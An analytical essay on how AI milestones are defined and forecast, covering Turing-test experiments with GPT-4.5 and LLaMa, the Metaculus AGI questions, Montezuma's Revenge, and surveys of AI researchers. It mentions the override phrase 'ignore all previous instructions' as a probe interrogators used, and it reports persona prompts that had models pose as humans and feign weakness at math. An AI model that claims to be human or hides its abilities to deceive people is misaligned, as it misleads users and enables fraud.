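A three-party test doesn't have this weakness, because the interrogator has to choose between the machine and a person. In three-party tests of older language models, interrogators picked out the machine more than 90% of the time. Jones and Bergen began new experiments in 2025 and report very different results in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026).

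The researchers recruited 126 undergraduates at the University of California San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Each participant played eight games, four as interrogator and four as witness. The interrogator chatted with a human witness and a machine on a split screen for up to five minutes, then said which was the person. The researchers analyzed 1,023 games, which had a median length of eight messages and 4.2 minutes.

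The language models GPT-4.5 and LLaMa-3.1-405B played the game under two kinds of prompt. In the plain prompt, the researchers told the model that it was about to take part in a Turing test and should convince the interrogator that it was human. They also gave it the game's instructions and some recent news. The persona prompt added a character, an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. The researchers had chosen this persona and these models after trying five prompts and seven models in an exploratory study. The baselines were ELIZA and GPT-4o with the plain prompt. The table gives each machine's win rate, the share of games in which the interrogator judged it to be the human.

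| Machine witness | Undergraduates | Prolific | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1, plain prompt | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, plain prompt | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o, plain prompt | 17% | 25% | 21% |

Interrogators picked GPT-4.5 with the persona as the human, over the real person, nearly three times in four. Without the persona, they picked it half as often, which was not significantly more often than they picked ELIZA. Students were clearly better than chance at telling the plain-prompt versions of GPT-4.5 and LLaMa-3.1 from a person, but the Prolific group was not. The students may have done better because they could ask each other about campus slang and lunch spots. Even so, most of them chose GPT-4.5 with its persona over a fellow student.

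To test whether five minutes was too short, Jones and Bergen ran the test again with 205 people from Prolific and conversations of exactly fifteen minutes. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they used GPT-5. Anyone verifying a milestone months later may also find that the original model is unavailable. With the persona prompt, GPT-5 won 59% of its games and LLaMa-3.1 won 56%, while ELIZA won 17%. LLaMa-3.1 and ELIZA both did worse than they had in the five-minute games with the Prolific group. The extra time may have helped interrogators a little, but it did not bring them above chance against either language model.

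Other researchers have since tried other languages and media. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports a preregistered test in Finnish, where the researchers had expected imitation to be harder. In 36 games, the judges' final verdicts were right 17 times, wrong 16 times and undecided 3 times, so the model passed. With so few games, this is weak evidence. Right verdicts outnumbered wrong ones by about 3% of games, but the reported spread implies a 95% interval from roughly −30% to +36%, so the judges could still have been fairly good at spotting the model.

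Machines did worse in speech. *Human or Machine?* (2026) reports that people classified spoken dialogues correctly about 73% of the time. In *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap*, Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues (2026) compared 37 AI systems with 636 people on six tasks, including captioning images, associating words and estimating colors. Across 72,191 tests, they found that the gap between AI systems and people was narrowing.

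### Longer tests with better judges

People doubted short tests with casual judges long before language models. In 2002 the inventor Ray Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that a computer would pass the Turing test by the end of 2029. *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) puts the stake at $20,000, which will go to a charity of the winner's choice. The rules, published as *A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002), specify much that Turing left open.

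Three judges each interview the computer and three human "foils" by text message, spending two hours with each candidate. The 24 hours of interviews give judges time to return to earlier answers, and a program like Goostman time to run out of ways to change the subject. The computer has to convince at least two judges that it is human. Each judge also ranks the four candidates from least to most human, and the computer's median rank must be at least as high as that of two of the foils. The ranking protects the test against gullible judges, because even a judge who thinks all four are human has to put one of them last.

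Some of the other clauses still work well. The foils may not have any machine enhancement, internal or external, which would now rule out a foil who secretly consults a chatbot. The computer may use any nonbiological technology, so a change in AI methods doesn't affect which systems can enter. A committee with one member from each side and a neutral third member works out the details. Kurzweil and Kapor, or the committee if either is unavailable, can change the rules only for stated reasons such as unfairness. The rules also provide for a final session in 2029, so settling the bet doesn't depend on a researcher taking an interest.

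With only three judges, a computer exactly as human-like as the foils could easily fail a trial through bad luck. It would have only a little more than an even chance of ranking high enough, with ties counting in its favor. A session includes at least three trials, but the rules don't state how many the computer has to pass.

Metaculus' *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022) has similar safeguards, most of them named in the title. "Long" means at least two consecutive hours of conversation. "Informed" means that all the judges and human participants are experts on current AI and its weaknesses, which protects against the ELIZA effect. "Adversarial" means that the judges do their best to identify the AI and the human participants do their best to show that they are human. Human participants can't be assumed to do this, since some of the human witnesses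 in Jones and Bergen's first experiment pretended to be machines for fun.

The AI passes if at least half the judges rate it more human than at least 20% of the people. With five people in the test, this means at least half the judges must rank it above at least one person. A perfect imitator would usually pass, because each judge would have only a one-in-six chance of ranking it last. But a poor imitator would do equally well if the judges were guessing, so the test depends on how well the judges can tell people from imitators.

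Experts may not be much better at this. In the first of Jones and Bergen's experiments, interrogators who reported knowing more about language models were more accurate, and so were those who had played more games. In the later experiments, self-reported knowledge made no consistent difference. Jones and Bergen found that interrogators were most often right when they typed nonsense or told the witness to ignore all previous instructions. Few people tried either, and those who did may have been better interrogators anyway, but an expert would probably know to try both. Jones and Bergen suggest recruiting experts in AI or psychology to find out whether anyone can reliably tell a model from a human.

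In October 2025, 525 forecasters on the Metaculus question *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (Barnett, 2020) gave Kurzweil an 85% chance of winning the bet. For the long adversarial test, 175 forecasters gave a median date of May 10, 2029, with a range from November 2026 to October 2033. Jones and Bergen's results satisfy neither set of rules, because their longest conversations lasted fifteen minutes and they did not recruit expert judges. In 2014, Kurzweil declined to claim victory based on Goostman and predicted a long period of dubious claims.

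The Metaculus question resolves only if someone persuades a group of AI experts to spend many hours on a test and then publishes a credible account of it. Nobody has committed to doing this. The median forecast date therefore partly reflects whether anyone will run the test, which is the same trivial pathway that spoiled the question about Dota 2. The bet's final session makes it less vulnerable to this problem.

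### What a pass shows

Jones and Bergen conclude that GPT-4.5 and LLaMa-3.1 have passed the test by Turing's own standard. They reject the complaint that the persona prompt was responsible for the result. They argue that every AI system needs some instructions, that a human also wrote ELIZA's replies, and that developers could train a model to behave the same way without a prompt. They also don't think stylistic tricks can entirely explain a pass, since the machine in a three-party test has to seem more human than half the real people it is compared with.

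This last argument is weaker than it looks. To beat a real person, a machine only has to do better on whatever the interrogator is paying attention to. Interrogators made small talk in 61% of the five-minute games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. The most common reasons they gave for their verdicts concerned style, such as a typo. GPT-4.5 also had the same knowledge with or without the persona prompt, yet adding the prompt alone raised its win rate from 36% to 73%. A pass is still some evidence of ability, because a weak model could not have used the prompt so well.

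"Increasingly, it's measuring humanlikeness," Bergen said of the test in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*. According to the 2026 paper, it measures how well a witness fits the interrogator's idea of a person and departs from the interrogator's idea of an AI. A machine can therefore seem more human than people do, and its results can change as interrogators' ideas change, even if the machine stays the same. ELIZA's first users found it human because it replied better than they expected of a machine. In the recent experiments, some interrogators judged it human because it was sarcastic or rude, which they did not expect of an AI.

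A milestone with such changeable judges is hard to compare across decades. One remedy might be to use a fixed language model as the judge. *Inverse Turing Bench* (2026) tests models in this role on 557 pairs of conversations from the three-party experiments. But on speech, the nine AI judges in *Human or Machine?* were right only 45% of the time on average, and several judged nearly every dialogue to be between two people.

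Critics disagree about whether a better test would help. A contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum, in *Large language models pass the Turing test*, would not call the 2025 result a pass until AI has passed under stricter conditions. The contributor accepts the linking assumption but wants a version of the test such as Kapor and Kurzweil's. Richard Glover, in The Skeptic's *The Turing test is no longer fit for purpose*, complains that people treat the test as a talisman and wants a different benchmark. Decades earlier, the philosophers Ned Block and John Searle had argued that no test of behavior could settle whether a machine is intelligent, because intelligence depends on the right kind of inner workings. On their view, even a two-hour test with expert judges would not answer Turing's original question.

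Stricter conditions make false alarms less likely, but not misses. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* quotes an example from Steve Worswick, who created Mitsuku. If a witness gives you the exact population of Norway, you will suspect a machine, and "no idea" would be a more human answer, though a less intelligent and less useful one. Jones and Bergen's interrogators reasoned the same way, and their verdicts that a witness must be human because it didn't know something were among their most accurate. Accordingly, the prompts that worked best in the two-party experiments instructed the model to be bad at math.

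An AI system could thus do most human work and still fail the test, either because its developers had not trained it to hide what it knows or because they had trained it never to claim to be human. A commenter on the Loebner post suggested that AI might automate all of AI research *before* it could win the silver medal. In that case, anyone waiting for the medal as a warning would get it too late. Expert judges make it more likely that a capable system will fail, because they know best which abilities to look for.

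The test does closely track whether people can tell when they are talking to a machine. Someone who worries about fraud or fake accounts can take Jones and Bergen's results almost at face value. If anything, the results understate the danger, because the interrogators knew that one of the two witnesses was a machine, and most people chatting online have no such warning. The two-hour interviews and expert judges would be a poor way to measure this danger, since the people a fraudster contacts are seldom experts and may decide within minutes.

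## Combining several tests in one question: the Metaculus questions on general AI

A machine that passes for human in a chat may be able to do little else. Someone who wants evidence of general ability can ask for several unrelated achievements from the same machine, in the hope that a trick that works on one test will fail on the others. Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, did this in one of the best-known forecasting questions about AI, which opened on Metaculus on January 18, 2020. A "weakly general" AI system has to do four things that a typical college-educated person should find easy:

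- pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner silver medal
- score at least 90% on a robust set of Winograd schemas, short puzzles about what a pronoun refers to
- reach the 75th percentile of human students on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college admissions exam, using only images of the exam pages
- learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from the screen and the normal controls, and explore all 24 rooms in the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play

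The system also has to be "unified". It should be able to explain its reasoning on an SAT problem, for example, or name the objects it sees during the game. This stops anyone from meeting the milestone by bundling four specialized programs.

### The three tests that language models met

The Turing test was included to show broad ability in conversation, and in 2020 it looked hard because the programs that entered such contests still relied mostly on scripted replies. GPT-4.5 met the criterion in 2025 if short games count. The Loebner contest has ended, so nobody can win its silver medal any more. Metaculus' *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal* (2021) closed in March 2025 with the verdict "Ambiguous". Whoever judges the question on weakly general AI has to decide which other tests are of the same type, and whether the five- and fifteen-minute games of Jones and Bergen can replace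 the Loebner finals of 2018, where judges had 25 minutes.

Winograd schemas began as an alternative to the Turing test that a program could not pass by changing the subject. They are named after the computer scientist Terry Winograd, who gave an example in 1972: "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." Here "they" refers to the councilmen. If you replace "feared" with "advocated", it refers to the demonstrators, although the grammar is the same. In 2012 Hector Levesque, Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern proposed a test made of such pairs. A program that guesses will get about half the questions right.

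They assumed that a machine would need common sense to do much better. You have to know something about councils and protests to answer Winograd's question. This discouraged people building symbolic programs, because somebody would have had to write down a huge number of everyday facts. The best program in a 2016 contest got 58%.

With pretrained models, researchers no longer had to write the facts down. A language model can assign a probability to any text, so they solved a schema by replacing the pronoun with each candidate and picking the more probable version. "Because the councilmen feared violence" fits the rest of the sentence better than "because the demonstrators feared violence", and a model trained on enough text will usually give it a higher probability. Further training on similar puzzles helped a lot.

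In July 2019 researchers at the Allen Institute for AI released WinoGrande, a set of about 44,000 new puzzles from which they had removed many that simple word associations could solve. People got 94% of these right, and the best model at most 79%. But a model with extra training on WinoGrande reached 90.1% on the original Winograd schemas. A model had therefore passed the original test six months before the Metaculus question opened, and without the word "robust" the question's criterion would already have been met. Davis and several colleagues, in a later review, also dated the defeat of the challenge to 2019, but they did not think that AI had acquired common sense that year.

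The SAT criterion combined mathematical reasoning with reading diagrams. In 2015 a program that translated geometry problems into logical formulas could answer only about half of the official SAT questions it tried, and the language models of 2020 still made mistakes in simple arithmetic. In March 2023 OpenAI reported that GPT-4 had scored 700 out of 800, around the 89th percentile; the 75th percentile was 600 in 2016. However, OpenAI had given the model the questions as text and added images only where a question needed one, so the test did not quite match the criterion.

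Another condition was that the system's training data contain fewer than ten SAT exams, although other mathematics problems were allowed. This was sensible when researchers assembled training data by hand and could count the exams in it. The web text used for pretraining is full of SAT practice tests, and developers may not know how many their training data contains. Read strictly, the limit disqualifies nearly every leading model since GPT-3, including models that can solve olympiad problems. The limit was still in effect after GPT-4 came out, when forecasters were quoting it. People who have tracked progress more recently leave it out, as if it no longer applied.

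Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School who writes about AI, is one of them. Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026) reports a February 2026 post in which Mollick said that GPT-4.5 had passed the Turing test, GPT-3 the Winograd schemas and GPT-4 the SAT, which left only the Atari game. He was generous to GPT-3, which by OpenAI's own figures scored just under 90% on the original schemas and no more than 78% on WinoGrande. Even GPT-4 reached only 87.5% on WinoGrande. Mollick also named three models where the question requires one, but by 2026 this hardly mattered, because a single leading model could easily handle both the puzzles and the exam.

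### Montezuma's Revenge

In the 1984 game Montezuma's Revenge, the player guides an explorer through the rooms of an Aztec temple. The first points come from picking up a key. To reach it, the player has to climb down, jump to a rope, cross the floor, avoid a rolling skull and climb up again, and almost any slip is fatal. People understand at once that a key is worth having. DeepMind's 2015 Atari program scored zero on this game, although it beat a professional tester at many others.

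A reinforcement-learning agent starts by pressing buttons more or less at random. This earns a few points within seconds in most Atari games but none in Montezuma's Revenge, so the agent has nothing to learn from. Even if reaching the key took only ten correct choices in a row, with eight options each time, random play would succeed about once in a billion attempts.

Researchers got around this by rewarding agents for reaching somewhere new. In a method OpenAI published in 2018, one neural network learns to predict the output of a second network, whose connections are random and fixed, for each screen the agent sees. The predictions are accurate for familiar screens and poor for unfamiliar ones, so the error can serve as a bonus for novelty. With this bonus, the agent found all 24 rooms in some runs. Later that year, researchers at Uber published Go-Explore, which got well past the first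 24 rooms by recording the places it had reached, returning to a promising one and exploring from there.

AI had therefore explored the whole temple before 2020. The difficult part of the criterion was the limit of 100 hours of play, which is 21.6 million frames at 60 frames per second. The OpenAI agent typically trained on about two billion frames, or roughly 9,000 hours. The limit was meant to require a system that could learn an unfamiliar task about as quickly as a person, and in early 2020 the obvious candidate was a better reinforcement-learning agent.

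Then the leading developers moved to language models, and very few people had a reason to run one on Montezuma's Revenge. Researchers who study exploration already regarded the game as largely solved. A model that takes several seconds to make each decision is also badly suited to a game that requires split-second jumps, unless someone pauses the game. Finishing a 1984 video game would not help a company sell more chatbot subscriptions.

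Developers and hobbyists have tried AI models on many other games. *hurtling through 2026* (2026), a review of one forecaster's predictions, reports that in May 2026 Claude Opus 4.7 became the first Claude model to finish Pokémon Red, after about 112,000 steps. Notebookcheck describes a run in which GPT-6 Astra completed Portal, a 3D puzzle game, in about 3,300 tool calls. Four of Google DeepMind's agents beat Minecraft in 27 hours, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind says four AI agents beat Minecraft in 27 hours*, but they wrote 2,783 programs to do it, which is hard to describe as using the standard controls. ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles whose rules the player has to discover, is now a better test of whether a model can learn an unfamiliar game. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on it in September 2026, at a cost of $26,000, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on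 ARC-AGI-3*.

The closest match to the Atari criterion came in early December 2026. *Open AI Agent Lumine 2 Beats Cyberpunk 2077 in 23.7 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that an agent finished the game's main story using only the pixels on the screen, the keyboard and the mouse. The agent was built from a small pretrained model and trained on more than 10,000 hours of play across 134 games. It might well manage Montezuma's Revenge, but it is unlikely to be the unified system the question requires, which must also satisfy a panel of judges. It is also unclear whether its training hours would count against the 100-hour limit.

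Money is probably not the obstacle. The Portal run cost less than $600, or at most 18 cents per call. If a model could already navigate the temple and needed twenty minutes of play at four decisions per second, it would make 4,800 calls, which would cost under $900 at 18 cents each. Learning from scratch for the full 100 hours could cost about $260,000, which is still a small sum for a leading developer. These figures are rough, and a model might well fail.

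The Montezuma's Revenge criterion has become less informative as well as less likely to be met. A language model may have read dozens of walkthroughs of the game. If it then explored all 24 rooms in twenty minutes, it would meet the wording of the criterion, but this would not be evidence that it can learn an unfamiliar task quickly.

A 2025 test gives only weak support to some people's view that a language model has already met the Montezuma's Revenge criterion. *Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games* tested Operator, OpenAI's first agent for using a computer, on a homemade platform game meant to be about as complex as the first level of Montezuma's Revenge. Operator recognized the hazards and worked out how to use a poorly explained grappling tool. It then got stuck on a ladder because it could not see that it was moving up, and finished only after the author told it to keep pressing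 the button. The author concluded that Operator had met the criterion as originally intended, since it had struggled only with vision and motor control. But the author had simplified the graphics, described the ladder in the instructions and given advice along the way, while the original game was hard precisely because nothing told the player what to do.

### A conjunction waits for its slowest part

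A milestone that requires several achievements at once is a conjunction, and it can give stronger evidence of general AI than a single test. Suppose there is a 50% chance that generally capable AI exists. If it does, it has a 95% chance of passing each of four tests; if not, the best narrower system has a 40% chance on each. Passing one test raises the probability of general AI from 50% to 70%. If the four tests are independent, a general system passes all of them 81% of the time (0.95 to the fourth power) and a narrower one 2.6% of the time, so four passes raise the probability to 97%.

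Independence is a strong assumption. Pretraining on text enabled AI systems to pass the Turing test, the schemas and the SAT within a few years of each other. If three of the tests always give the same result, they count as one, and passing every test raises the probability only to 85%.

Requiring a system to pass all four tests has a different weakness if people neglect one of them. Suppose again that the tests are independent, but that there is only a one-in-five chance that anyone runs the fourth. Four passes would be as strong evidence of general AI as before, but the absence of four passes would lower its probability only to 46%, rather than 16%.

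| Invented example, starting from 50% | General AI exists, if all four tests are passed | General AI exists, if they are not |
|---|---|---|
| Four independent tests, all of them run | 97% | 16% |
| Three of the tests stand or fall together | 85% | 10% |
| Independent tests, but the fourth is run one time in five | 97% | 46% |

Neglect also distorts forecasts of the date, because a conjunction resolves on the date of its last part. For example, AI might become able to meet all four criteria on January 1, 2026, and developers might announce three of the results immediately. If there is then a 20% chance each year that someone runs the fourth test and publishes a success, the chance that the question is still open is 80% after one year, 64% after two, 51% after three and 41% after four. A forecaster who knew all of this would correctly give a median date in early 2029, three years after the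 capability arrived. If the yearly chance were 90%, the median would be in April 2026, even though AI's capabilities would be the same.

Anthony's rules partly reduce this problem. As quoted by Our World in Data (2023), they accept a "confident credible statement" from the developers in place of a demonstration, and a small panel settles disputes. A company could therefore resolve the question with a sentence in a press release, if people believed it, though no company has much to gain from doing so. The question resolves to the date when information about the system and its capabilities first became public, even if the panel rules much later.

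A writer could instead require any three of the four tests. By Mollick's count, such a question would have resolved in 2025 with GPT-4.5, if one accepts that a single model had passed all three. But the same method was used to pass all three tests, so passing them would have meant little more than passing one. Publishing a separate forecast for each test alongside the combined one is easier to defend, because readers could then see that one old video game accounts for nearly all of the remaining delay.

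A Metaculus question covers something close to that part. *When will AI be able to learn to play Montezuma's Revenge* sets a limit of thirty minutes, which is far stricter than 100 hours. In December 2024, its 58 forecasters gave a median date of July 27, 2025. By May 2025 the median was January 29, 2026, and by August 2025 it was February 28, 2026. Each time, the median was six to nine months away. Only three more people had joined by August, which suggests the game attracts little interest.

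### The stricter question

Metaculus has a second question, about the first "general" AI system rather than the first "weakly general" one. Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* reproduces most of its criteria. The system must pass a two-hour, adversarial Turing test in which participants can send images and audio as well as text. It must average at least 90% on the exam questions of MMLU and solve at least 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a programming benchmark, on the first attempt. Finally, given a suitable robot body and instructions written for people, it must assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4, a Formula One car.

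Both benchmarks were hard when they came out, MMLU in 2020 and APPS in 2021. GPT-3 answered less than half of MMLU correctly. Both have since gone out of date, as benchmarks usually do. The requirement to assemble a model car is a better safeguard, because a system trained only on text can't put together hundreds of small parts. It rules out a false alarm from a system like GPT-4, but it also makes a miss more likely, since an AI that could replace every office worker would fail if it couldn't build the car.

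Building a model Ferrari, like exploring the temple, is a test that researchers have little reason to choose. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language models control robots using simple control problems, a simulated humanoid, a robotic arm and a real four-legged robot. The stricter question allows for this better than the weaker one does, because it accepts "the equivalent" of the car and requires only a single demonstration that is sufficiently similar. A robot that assembled a flat-pack wardrobe or a gearbox might count. Manifold, a prediction market that copied the question, allows it to be resolved by a demonstration, a developer's statement or a panel's verdict, so the panel would not have to wait for a dispute.

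Even so, some people expect the stricter question to resolve too early. In Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, traders gave a 76% chance that the market's creator would not be comfortable calling the winning system AGI. Very few people took part, so the figure is weak evidence. But the worry is reasonable, because a rigid system that could not acquire new abilities might still pass all four tests.

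### What the forecasts track

In mid-2023, The Decoder reported that Metaculus forecasters expected "weak human-like AI" in January 2026, about 25 years earlier than they had predicted in early 2020. The table shows the median dates since then. Half of the forecasters' combined probability falls before each date.

| Forecast made | Weakly general AI | General AI | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2023 | January 2026 | | The Decoder |
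| July 2025 | May 2, 2027 | | Metaculus |
| August 2025 | April 19, 2027 | | Metaculus |
| Late October 2025 | October 17, 2027 | June 2033 | Anthony |
| February 2026 | | April 2033 | Longterm Wiki |
| March 2026 | | September 2032 | Longterm Wiki |
| June 2026 | June 23, 2028 | | Metaculus |
| Second half of 2026 | September 3, 2027 | November 8, 2030 | Metaculus |

The median fell by 25 years between 2020 and 2023 because forecasters learned that language models could do things they had expected to take decades. From 2023 to June 2026, the median for weakly general AI moved nearly two and a half years later, and the earlier median date of January 2026 passed. AI improved enormously during those three years, but a reader who took the series for a measure of progress would have concluded that it had stalled.

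The invented example with the neglected test explains this pattern. If the chance that somebody runs the last test is the same each year, the median date always stays the same distance ahead. The actual median was 22 months away in July 2025 and 24 months away in both October 2025 and June 2026. A constant distance of 24 months corresponds to a chance of about 29% per year. Forecasters may have had something more complicated in mind, but they predicted as if the event had a constant chance of happening each year.

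Later in 2026 the median jumped forward by more than nine months. Half of the probability then lay between September 23, 2026 and November 1, 2029, and both questions were still open. The forecasters may have been impressed by the new models' skill at games or thought it more likely that someone would finally try the Atari test, but we can't tell which from the median.

Defenders of these questions reply that forecasters read the detailed criteria, so the forecast is a good answer to a precise question, and the fault lies with people who quote it as a date for AGI. At least some forecasters do seem to read the criteria. A trader in Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, a market tied to the same criteria, bet on "no" and gave Montezuma's Revenge and the requirement for a unified system as the reasons. The receding median is further evidence, since forecasters who went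 by the title alone would surely have moved their dates earlier as the models improved. Other readers are less careful. The write-up of the Operator test, whose author follows the weaker question closely, says that question includes the two-hour Turing test, which belongs to the stricter one.

The defence is right about the forecasters, but it doesn't help readers. Once the resolution criteria no longer match the title, the more faithfully people forecast the criteria, the less the result has to do with the title. Anyone who already considered GPT-4 weakly general would have had to treat the Metaculus date as a forecast of when an AI would pass the video game test.

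The same fault affects other forecasts that depend on this question. Metaculus also has a question on how many months will pass between the first weakly general AI and the first superintelligent one, with a median of 28.1 months. The months are counted from when the question on weakly general AI resolves. If the Atari test delays that by two years, the measured gap shrinks by two years, and AI will seem to have gone from modest to superhuman abilities alarmingly fast.

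The stricter question has so far remained more informative about AI progress. Its median moved from June 2033 to November 2030 within about a year, including months when the weaker question's median was moving later. The same kind of neglect could still make it less informative. If AI passes the two-hour Turing test before anyone tests a robot on the model car or a similar task, the median for general AI will also start to move later.

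## Writing a list of tasks: the milestones in surveys of AI researchers

A list of tasks with a separate forecast for each avoids this problem, because if researchers neglect a video game, only the date for that game is delayed. The best-known such list comes from surveys of AI researchers that Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts and several colleagues began in 2016. AI has gone through two changes of paradigm since the oldest tasks on the list were written.

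### The 32 tasks of 2016

Grace, Salvatier and colleagues describe the first survey in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). In May and June 2016 they contacted 1,634 researchers who had published at either of two leading machine learning conferences the year before, and 352 replied. They asked when machines would do all human work, and also asked about 32 narrower tasks, from folding laundry to writing a bestseller. Each person received four of these tasks at random, so each task got between 24 and 52 answers.

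Some respondents gave the number of years until a task had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. Others gave the chance that it would be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years. The researchers fitted a curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves. By this method, 20 of the 32 tasks had at least a 50% chance of becoming feasible within ten years.

AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) reproduces the questions, which counted a task as "feasible" if a leading lab could get an AI system to do it within a year. Respondents had to ignore whether any lab would choose to. This definition removes the trivial pathway that spoiled the question about Dota 2, since forecasters no longer have to guess which games will interest OpenAI. But it also means nobody can settle the question just by looking at what labs have done.

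Grace and colleagues developed the questions in interviews with machine learning researchers, and the tasks reflect what researchers in the field were working on. Six of the tasks cite papers from 2015 or 2016. One is for a neural network to learn to sort lists much longer than any it has trained on, and its description lists three experimental kinds of network and whether each had managed something similar. Another is to recognize a platypus in nature photos after seeing only one picture of a platypus. A third is to beat the best Go players after training on no more games than they have played. According to the task description, AlphaGo had probably played a hundred million games, and Lee Sedol 50,000.

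The tasks fall roughly into five groups:

- Nine involve games or virtual worlds, and most of these suit a reinforcement-learning agent.
- Eight involve images, speech or translation, which networks were then learning from labeled examples.
- Three need a robot.
- Two ask a system to work out a program, such as a sorting method, from examples.
- Ten describe something people produce, such as a theorem, a history essay or a pop song, and give no hint of a method.

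None of the 32 mentions a language model.

### Levermore's scores

Patrick Levermore (2023) of the research group Rethink Priorities compared the forecasts with what labs had done. A task is "feasible" if a lab could do it within a year, so Levermore counted a task as feasible by about the start of 2022 if a lab had publicly done it by February 2023. Ten of the 32 tasks qualified, and the respondents had expected about nine.

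Levermore also calculated a Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast probability for each task and the outcome (1 if AI has met the task, 0 if not). A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. The respondents scored 0.21. They would have done worse if they had expected every task to take 1.5 times as long (0.26) or two thirds as long (0.29), so they were about right on the overall speed of progress.

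Levermore also concluded, more tentatively, that the respondents had been right about which areas would move fastest. Shuffling the forecasts at random among the tasks raised the score to 0.31, but that was a single shuffle, and the average over all possible shuffles would be about 0.27. A tougher comparison is with someone who expected nine tasks to succeed but had no idea which ones. That person could have given every task a 28% chance and scored about 0.22, which the respondents barely beat. Levermore rounded most of their probabilities down to 10%, 50% or 90%, which counts against them, so they may have known a little more than the score suggests.

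The total of ten was close to the expected nine because two kinds of error canceled out. Respondents had given eight tasks at least an even chance of being achieved by the start of 2022. AI had achieved four of these, including winning at poker and answering factual questions using the internet. The four it had not achieved were StarCraft, Angry Birds, learning Atari games quickly and folding laundry, all of which involve games or robots. AI had also achieved six tasks that the typical respondent had expected to take ten years, including transcribing speech, writing simple Python code and answering open-ended questions. These six tasks account for about 70% of the total penalty in the Brier score.

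The table applies the five groups to Levermore's verdicts.

| Kind of task | Number of tasks | At least an even chance by the start of 2022 | Met, according to Levermore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games and virtual worlds | 9 | 4 | 2 |
| Images, speech and translation | 8 | 1 | 3 |
| Robots | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Programs learned from examples | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Questions, writing, music and mathematics | 10 | 1 | 3 |
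| All | 32 | 8 | 10 |

Levermore wrote that AI had progressed faster than expected in text and coding and more slowly in games and robotics. One would expect this pattern if the 2016 respondents had assumed that reinforcement learning would continue to lead the field. The totals alone would not have shown that the field's leading method had changed.

### Judging what is "feasible"

A lab that succeeds at a task shows that the task is feasible, but a task may be feasible even if no lab has announced a success. Levermore counted only public achievements, because there was no way of knowing what labs could do if they tried. This makes the forecasters look too optimistic about tasks that nobody attempted. For example, they had given Angry Birds a 90% chance within six years. In the comments on another copy of the post, *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"* (2023),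 Levermore attributed the failure mostly to labs not seriously trying. Levermore also guessed that, with a year's effort, labs would have had a 40–50% chance of managing two of four neglected tasks (Angry Birds, laundry, quick Atari learning and Go from few games). Under the survey's definition, the verdicts should have rested on guesses like this one.

Other disputes in the same comments have more to do with method. In the Python task, the system is "given only" a description of a sorted list and some examples of sorting. OpenAI's Codex, a language model for code, could easily write the program, but Zach Stein-Perlman of AI Impacts thought it was disqualified because its training data was full of sorting programs. Levermore replied that the restriction applied to what the system receives after training. The question would hardly have arisen in 2016, because a network trained to sort lists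 would have seen little besides lists. Pretraining made "given" ambiguous, just as it did with "hardcoded knowledge".

Other verdicts depended on thin evidence. Levermore decided that AI could explain its moves in any computer game after playing Scrabble with ChatGPT and asking it to imagine watching another program play Montezuma's Revenge. A commenter pointed out that DeepMind's StarCraft program had beaten 99.8% of players but not the champions, so Levermore changed the StarCraft verdict to unmet. These two changes moved the Brier score from 0.19 to 0.21. Levermore later accepted that Microsoft's Bing chatbot could write a good high school essay, but did not change the essay verdict because Bing had come out slightly too late. Counting the essay milestone as met would have raised the score to 0.24, almost as bad as answering 50% every time.

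In a late 2019 survey reported in *Forecasting AI Progress*, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) tried to solve this problem by asking researchers when tasks would be "achieved and made public". Anyone can check whether this has happened, but respondents again have to predict whether a lab will bother to do the task.

The new wording was strictly harder to satisfy than the old one, because a lab can't achieve something that isn't feasible. Other writers can copy this advantage. If respondents gave an earlier date than in 2016, they must have become more optimistic, whereas a later date might only have allowed for the delay between being able to do something and doing it. The new dates were earlier for 13 of the 18 old tasks in the comparison, so Zhang and colleagues could conclude that respondents had become more optimistic about those 13, even though the question had changed.

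Judges can still disagree about what a lab has achieved. One task was to beat professional testers at all Atari games. Zhang and colleagues counted it as achieved in March 2020, when DeepMind's Agent57 beat the human benchmark, but Levermore marked it as unmet three years later. The task covers all Atari games, while the benchmark includes only 57.

### The surveys of 2022 and 2023

Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025), report on two further surveys, with 738 respondents in 2022 and 2,778 in October 2023. They used the word "feasible" again and asked about all 32 old tasks, including any they thought AI had already achieved. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes the 2023 survey as a rerun with almost all the same questions.

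The 2023 survey added seven tasks:

- build a website that handles payments, from a set of specifications
- fine-tune an open-source language model so that it does better on a chosen benchmark
- find and patch a security flaw in an open-source project with more than 100,000 users
- replicate a machine learning study from a leading conference
- carry out a new machine learning study and write a paper good enough for such a conference
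- install the electrical wiring in a new house
- solve a long-standing unsolved problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems

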